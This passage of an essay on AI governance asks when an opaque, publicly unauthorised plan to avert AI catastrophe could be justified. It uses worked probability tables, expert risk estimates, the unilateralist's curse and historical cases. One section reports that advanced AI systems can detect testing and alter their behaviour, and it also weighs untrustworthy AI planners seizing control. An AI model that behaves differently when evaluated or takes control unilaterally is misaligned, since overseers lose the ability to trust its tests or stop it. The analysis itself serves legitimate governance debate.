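A company hardly needs the public's permission to slow itself down. But Anthropic also chooses how fast to keep going, and the public has not agreed to that pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asked why the public should leave that choice to a company that was winning the race and preparing to sell its shares. Landemore and Tang added that when a company engages its own evaluators and is judged against its own limits, those evaluators cannot reassure a rival company, let alone a rival government.

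Amodei asks for public authority too. His second essay proposes letting the government block dangerous models, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes its view that federal law should be a floor that states may exceed. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies had asked the American government, in the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of AI development. Mousicos reported that there was still no federal AI law by the end of October.

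Without an antitrust waiver, even an effective slowdown might be illegal if the companies agreed on it together. On 18 September 2026, according to the Associated Press, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, which owns the Grok chatbot, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one.

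American law generally forbids competitors to agree to restrict what they produce. To prove such an agreement, the subscribers would normally have to show more than similar public statements. If they did, the companies' good intentions might not help them. An engineers' society once defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected that defence and held that such arguments should be made to Congress.

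The lawsuit makes a legal complaint close to the one about legitimacy. A slowdown restricts what other people can buy, and a legislature has the authority to decide that for them, but a few chief executives do not. This is true even though the companies may well be right that AI is moving too fast, and the subscribers may only want better chatbots sooner. The lawsuit also lets people outside the companies contest the slowdown, which they can do because they know and understand what the companies said.

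| Plan | Who can follow it | Whom its backers have asked | What they admit it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | Almost anyone, though it leaves out the means | People who chose to sign, and 2,000 American adults, about the aim only | Very little |
| MIRI's draft treaty | An attentive voter | No public vote yet; governments would decide | Useful AI, some freedom of research, the American lead, some secrets and profits |
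| Open Agency Architecture | Experts, with reports for everyone else | Nobody yet; stakeholders would bargain and vote | Speed, and perhaps the race if rivals do not join |
| Company slowdowns | Almost anyone | Nobody outside the industry, though Amodei wants legislation | A few weeks of progress |

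## How certain the danger and the planner must be to justify an opaque plan

The case for an opaque plan usually rests on two claims, that catastrophe is likely and that plans people can understand will probably fail. Someone could accept both and still reject the plan, because the planner might be mistaken or dishonest. A small calculation shows how much confidence in the planner is needed to justify the plan. Its numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured them.

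### A worked calculation

The calculation uses four chances:

- d is the chance of catastrophe if nobody does anything.
- a is the chance that governments adopt the understandable plan and it works.
- t is the chance that the opaque plan and its planner deserve trust.
- r is the chance that somebody carries a trustworthy opaque plan through.

With the understandable plan, there is a 1 − d chance that no catastrophe was coming anyway. If one was coming, the plan prevents it with chance a, and if the plan fails, the danger is the same as before. The chance of survival is therefore:

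(1 − d) + ad

The opaque plan works the same way, with r in place of a, as long as the planner is trustworthy. If not, assume that humanity loses everything, even where no catastrophe was coming. The chance of survival is then:

t[(1 − d) + rd]

Suppose a is 0.21, as it would be if governments had a 30% chance of adopting a halt and the halt then had a 70% chance of working. Suppose r is 0.8, which makes a sound opaque plan almost four times as likely to succeed. The last column gives the value of t above which the opaque plan is the better bet.

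| d | Survival with the halt | Survival with a trustworthy opaque plan | t needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 28.9% | 82% | 35% |
| 50% | 60.5% | 90% | 67% |
| 10% | 92.1% | 98% | 94% |

When d is 10%, humanity has a 90% chance of surviving without any plan. A trustworthy opaque plan improves on the halt by only six points, while an untrustworthy one loses the halt's entire 92% chance of survival. The opaque plan is therefore the better choice only if the odds that the planner is trustworthy are better than about 16 to 1. When d is 90%, a trustworthy plan gains 53 points over the halt and an untrustworthy one loses only 29, so it can be worth backing a planner who is probably untrustworthy. A plan with an even chance of avoiding mass death, roughly the standard in *AGI Ruin*, would beat this halt only if d were above about 63%.

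The halt's chance of success, a, matters much more when d is high. If d is 90%, the opaque plan needs a t of only 12% when a is zero, but 67% when a is 50%. If d is 10%, it needs 92% and 97% respectively, so it hardly matters whether politicians will cooperate. Two people who both expect doom can therefore disagree about opaque plans just because one has more faith in diplomacy.

### Giving legitimacy its own weight

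The calculation so far covers only survival. People who think authorisation matters for its own sake can treat survival under an imposed plan as worth slightly less than survival under one the public has authorised. If they discount survival under the imposed plan by 5%, they are indifferent between certain survival under that plan and a 95% chance of survival under the authorised one. t has to be higher to make up for the discount.

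| d | t needed, survival only | With a 5% discount | With a 10% discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 37% | 39% |
| 50% | 67% | 71% | 75% |
| 10% | 94% | 99% | No t is high enough |

A 10% discount is large. It means accepting a one-in-ten chance that everybody dies to avoid a rescue without permission, and few people would choose that for their children. A discount of 1% or 2% is easier to defend, and it makes little difference when the danger is great. When the danger is small, the two plans are nearly as good as each other, so a modest discount can determine which is better. When d is 10%, anyone who discounts by more than 6% should refuse even a planner they trust completely. Seth Lazar left open how close two plans must be to count as "comparably" valuable, and the discount is one way to quantify this.

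The discount applied to an opaque plan should reflect only how much less authorisation it has than the understandable one. An understandable plan can lack some authorisation too, as when Washington and Beijing impose a halt on smaller countries, and an opaque plan that voters had knowingly approved would deserve a smaller discount than a secret one. Someone who thinks it is always wrong to govern people without their permission will reject this weighing altogether, because for them no chance of survival makes up for the wrong.

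### Expert estimates of the danger

AI researchers disagree widely about d. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 of them estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment. The median was 5%, the mean was 16.2%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%, as Kauk reports in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026). Kauk put the same question to 241 language models, which gave a median of 10%, with the middle 90% between 3.5% and 15.8%. The models' agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, since 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. A planner who asked several AI systems about d might get similar answers that all came from the same polls.

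Individual estimates are even further apart. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists Yudkowsky at above 95%, the safety researcher Paul Christiano at 46%, and Yoshua Bengio at 20%. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, adds the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99.99%, and Yann LeCun, who thinks an AI catastrophe is much less likely than nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton estimates 10% to 20%, but says anybody who gives such a number is "just making a wild guess".

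These people are answering different questions. Some mean extinction, others the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control, and some are thinking of the next decade, others of the next century. In September 2026 Christiano warned about timing as much as the total risk when he described a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", as Chivers reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026).

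The more careful surveys specify the event and the date. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts estimated in May and June 2026 the chance that AI would kill more than 10% of the world's people within a five-year period. Their median estimate for this happening by 2100 was 2% if AI progress was slow and 10% if it was rapid. The slow scenario, in which AI remains a capable assistant to human workers, already looks outdated, since AI systems solved several famous mathematical problems within months of the survey. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, describes a project in which AI systems estimated the chance that AI kills roughly a billion people at below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050.

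Harford doubts that swapping such numbers is a good way to start serious conversations about AI, partly because even an accurate forecast may not help anyone decide what to do. That is fair, but to decide on an opaque plan we mostly need to know whether d is nearer 10% or 90%, not its precise value.

| Whose estimate | d | t needed |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute experts, slow progress | 2% | 99% |
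| AI researchers in 2023, median | 5% | 97% |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts, rapid progress | 10% | 94% |
| Yoshua Bengio | 20% | 88% |
| Paul Christiano | 46% | 70% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Above 95% | Below 31% |

The true d may be somewhat higher than these estimates, because forecasters presumably allow for the chance that somebody acts in time, whereas d is conditional on nobody doing so. Even so, at most of these estimates, an opaque plan would be justified only if the planner were very trustworthy.

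A danger can be serious enough to require action without being great enough to justify an opaque plan. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, many risk-governance frameworks class a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as "intolerable", a level that would normally make countermeasures mandatory. This is a strong argument for a halt, but at the same 10%, an opaque plan would be justified only if there were at least a 94% chance that the planner deserved trust.

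### Why nobody can estimate t well

For an opaque plan to deserve trust, the system that designed it must have acceptable aims, its forecast must be right, and the people who control the launch must not abuse their position. If these three conditions are independent, a t of 94% requires about 98% confidence in each. Few people would have that much confidence even in a government they had watched for decades.

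Nobody can check an opaque plan itself, so people have to test the planner, and the tests are unreliable. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) says that the most advanced AI systems can often tell when they are being tested and sometimes change their behaviour accordingly.

Suppose people start with even odds that a system is trustworthy (t = 50%), and trustworthy systems always pass the test. If the test catches half of the bad systems, a pass raises t to 67%. If it catches one in ten, a pass raises t only to 53%. To raise t to 94%, the test would have to catch about 94% of bad systems. To confirm that it did, people would need a collection of bad systems as capable as the one they were testing.

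d and t should also not be chosen separately, because the same facts affect both. Scher and colleagues expect trouble largely because nobody can reliably give an AI particular goals or predict how it would act in situations unlike its training. If that is why d is 90%, it is also a reason to distrust an AI planner built with the same methods. In the simplest version, t is 1 − d, and the opaque plan is worse than the halt at every level of danger. When d is 90%, t is 10% but would need to be 35%, and when d is 10%, t is 90% but would need to be 94%.

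So the opaque plan is preferable only if the world is dangerous but this particular planner is not. That could happen if one careful laboratory had learned to build trustworthy systems and a dozen careless ones had not, which is close to what MIRI imagined in 2017. But the careful laboratory would have to convince outsiders of this while the careless ones all made the same claim about themselves.

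### The price of delay

Winning consent takes time, and catastrophe might happen meanwhile. If the monthly chance of catastrophe is m, the chance that it happens during a year spent winning consent is 1 − (1 − m)¹². That is about 11% if m is 1%, and about 1% if m is 0.1%.

Harford quotes Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who thinks there is a greater than 10% chance that AI kills everyone within a decade. Spread evenly, 10% in a decade is roughly 0.09% a month, but the risk should probably rise as AI systems become more capable. A year of debate may therefore carry much less risk now than it would later, which is a good reason to have the debate early.

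Seeking consent adds risk only for as long as it delays the launch. If engineers need eight months to build the devices in the design anyway, a twelve-month debate that starts at once delays the launch by four months, which adds about 4% risk at the higher rate.

Delay can also allow time for testing. If the risk is 1% a month, a year of testing is worth the delay if it raises t from 70% to 79%. If the risk is 0.1% a month, testing has to raise t only to 71%.

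Waiting also gives people time to try the halt first. Suppose d is 90% and t is 50%, which is above the bar of 35%. Launching the opaque plan at once gives a 41% chance of survival. If people try the halt and launch the opaque plan only if the halt fails, the chance is 21% + (79% × 41%), or 53%, if waiting adds no risk. If they need a year to find out whether the halt has worked, and the risk is 1% a month, the chance is 47%, which is still better than launching at once. At 3% a month it falls to 37%, which is worse. So even people who trust an opaque plan enough to use it should usually hold it in reserve, unless the danger is very close.

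### The unilateralist's curse

If several groups could each launch an opaque plan, the most confident group would decide for everyone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) showed in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* how this makes rash action more likely. If each of N actors independently has a chance p of wrongly judging that it must act, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. When p is 10%, that chance is 41% with five actors and 65% with ten.

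Each actor in this model wants only the common good and is as likely to underestimate a plan's value as to overestimate it. The problem is like an auction, where the winner has often paid too much. As Armstrong points out in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse* (2016), everyone else thought the item was worth less.

Estimates of t have the same problem. Suppose d is 50%, so t must be above 67%, and the planner's true t is 60%. If each group's estimate has a typical error of ten points (one standard deviation), each group has about a 24% chance of wrongly thinking that t is high enough. With five groups, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is about 74%.

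Groups that know about the curse can set a higher threshold for acting. In one version of the model by Bostrom and colleagues, each of two actors should act only if its estimate of the benefit is at least about half a standard deviation above zero. With four actors, the threshold rises to a full standard deviation. Voting is simpler. Requiring a second member's agreement in a group of five cuts the chance of a mistaken launch from 41% to 8%, and requiring a majority cuts it to below 1%. These figures assume that the members' errors are independent, but five laboratories that consulted similar AI systems could all make the same mistake. Kauk's results suggest that different systems give similar answers on this subject.

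It also matters who votes. Bostrom and colleagues observe that some people are unable to act only because they once judged the action a bad idea and so never developed the ability. A vote among those who can act may therefore favour action. This applies well to AI, since the laboratories able to obtain an opaque plan would be the ones that kept building powerful systems while others held back. Bostrom and colleagues also consider giving a vote to everyone the decision would affect, which for a plan to end AI risk would be the whole world, but they leave open whether to do so.

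The curse also affects vetoes. If a halt needs five governments to agree, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly refusing, there is again a 41% chance that at least one does. This is a reason to limit how many governments can block a halt. Rendall and colleagues also apply the curse to the AI race, because even developers who try to act responsibly will disagree about what is safe, and the least cautious may determine the outcome. So the curse is a reason to stop the race, but not to let one group stop it alone.

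Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support their advice. Dissidents and inventors have often done good by ignoring the people around them. In 1971 Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, and most colleagues with the same access would presumably have voted against it. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* builds its case on this concession. But the United States would have recovered if Ellsberg had been wrong. History contains only the unilateral acts that humanity survived, so it is a poor guide to gambles that could kill everyone.

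### India in 1976 and America in early 2020

Indira Gandhi had governed India under a state of emergency since June 1975, censoring newspapers and jailing opponents. In April 1976 her health minister, Karan Singh, announced a new population policy. He called waiting for education and economic growth to lower the birth rate "not a practical solution" and urged "a direct assault" because "the time factor is so pressing", according to the text in NPTEL's *Module 10*, an Indian university lecture. He claimed that the public was now ready for much stricter measures, and left states free to make sterilisation compulsory.

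Indian authorities reported around 8 million sterilisations during the emergency, most of them forced vasectomies, according to *Sterilization regret in India*. *Getting family planning and population back on track* blames the coercion for Gandhi's defeat in the next election, in 1977.

Many experts had shared the fear. Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* (1968) predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. The mass famine never came, mainly because farmers grew far more food. The sterilisations did not prevent it by keeping down India's population, which grew from 548 million in 1971 to 1.027 billion in 2001, according to Visaria's *Population policy*, and has since passed 1.4 billion. Indian women now have about two children on average, compared with about five in the 1970s, and most of that fall happened without legal compulsion, though not without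 abuse. Outlook India's *Emergency Mass Sterilisations* describes a much later camp where organisers misled or coerced poor women. The 1970s campaign may also have harmed its own cause, since *Down But Not Out* reports that memories of it may still be putting Indian men off vasectomy.

In early 2020 the opposite mistake led to deaths. South Korea and the United States confirmed their first Covid-19 cases about a day apart in January. South Korea authorised a private company's test in early February and was soon testing thousands of people a day. In the United States, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention sent out faulty test kits, and until 29 February other laboratories generally needed the drug regulator's permission to use their own tests. In Seattle, the researcher Helen Chu had a working test and swabs from a flu study, but no permission to test the swabs for the virus. Her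 team went ahead in late February and found a local teenager who had it. When infections double every three days, a week's delay leaves about five times as many people infected. Nobody knows exactly how many deaths faster testing would have prevented.

Skipping the procedure did not always work either. In March the regulator let companies sell antibody tests without prior review, and in May it tightened the rules because many of the tests were unreliable.

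People understood both the sterilisations and the tests, so neither case is about opacity, but the differences between them matter to an opaque plan. People could count Covid cases daily and check a test against samples known to contain the virus, and regulators could withdraw a bad test. The population catastrophe was only a forecast, and surgeons often cannot undo a vasectomy. An opaque plan is more like the Indian campaign, since the catastrophe it is meant to prevent is also a forecast and the plan might be impossible to undo. Covid is a good argument for not making people wait for a permit to use things they can check, but that does not help a planner whose design nobody can check.

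### Halfway measures

Planners could give people some say in an opaque plan by limiting it to steps that people can reverse, such as disabling chips for a month instead of destroying them. Suppose people stopped half of all untrustworthy plans before any lasting harm, leaving the world where it started. The t that the opaque plan needs would fall from 94% to 89% when d is 10%, from 67% to 55% when d is 50%, and from 35% to 31% when d is 90%. So reversibility helps, but it does not justify an opaque plan from a planner whose trustworthiness is doubtful when the danger is small.

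Bostrom and colleagues warn that the unilateralist's curse is milder for reversible actions but still applies. People waste resources on undoing mistakes, harm may happen before anyone notices, and actors who disagree may keep undoing each other's work. Some steps also look reversible but aren't. In 1859 Thomas Austin, an Australian grazier, imported a dozen or two wild rabbits from England and reportedly said that a few could do little harm. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. With an opaque design, nobody could tell in advance which steps only looked reversible, so engineers would have to test the methods for undoing them, starting on a small scale.

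Agreeing on a plan in advance removes much of the risk of delay. Britain could pass its Coronavirus Act in six days partly because officials had already drafted a bill for a flu pandemic. Scher and colleagues want treaty measures ready for when leaders become alarmed enough to adopt them. If preparation shortened a negotiation from twelve months to one, the total risk during the negotiation would fall from 11% to 1%, assuming a monthly risk of 1%. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety. They settled on guidelines for resuming it at the Asilomar conference in February 1975.

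A legislature could approve the conditions for using an opaque design before the design existed. It might require that governments had tried a halt and failed, and that two independent panels put d above 80% and t above 60%. At that d, the calculation requires a t of only 44%, and the margin allows for the unilateralist's curse. Voters could understand these conditions and debate them calmly while they still had other options.

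The risk is that somebody falsely declares that the conditions hold. In August 1964 the US Congress authorised President Johnson to use force in south-east Asia after reports of two attacks on American ships in the Gulf of Tonkin, the second of which almost certainly never happened. Only two senators voted against the resolution. A planner who controlled the evidence about d could mislead a legislature in the same way, so the panels would need their own sources of information.

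When there is no time to seek approval for a plan beforehand, approval can come afterwards, but it is worth having only if a refusal would change something. The American War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires presidents who send forces into hostilities without Congress's approval to report within 48 hours, and generally to stop within 60 days unless Congress agrees. Presidents have found ways around this, as Barack Obama did in 2011 by arguing that the bombing of Libya did not amount to "hostilities". An opaque plan could likewise end by default unless voters or legislators renewed it, but only if it could be stopped safely. Even then, stopping it might not undo the harm already done. India's voters helped end the sterilisation campaign in 1977, but they could not reverse the operations.

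The prospect of a verdict can also make planners more careful before a launch. A planner who expects to go to prison if a court finds the launch unjustified will probably demand a higher t, which offsets some of the unilateralist's curse. This deterrent fails if a successful launch gives the planner control of the world's computers, so someone else would have to hold the controls from the start.
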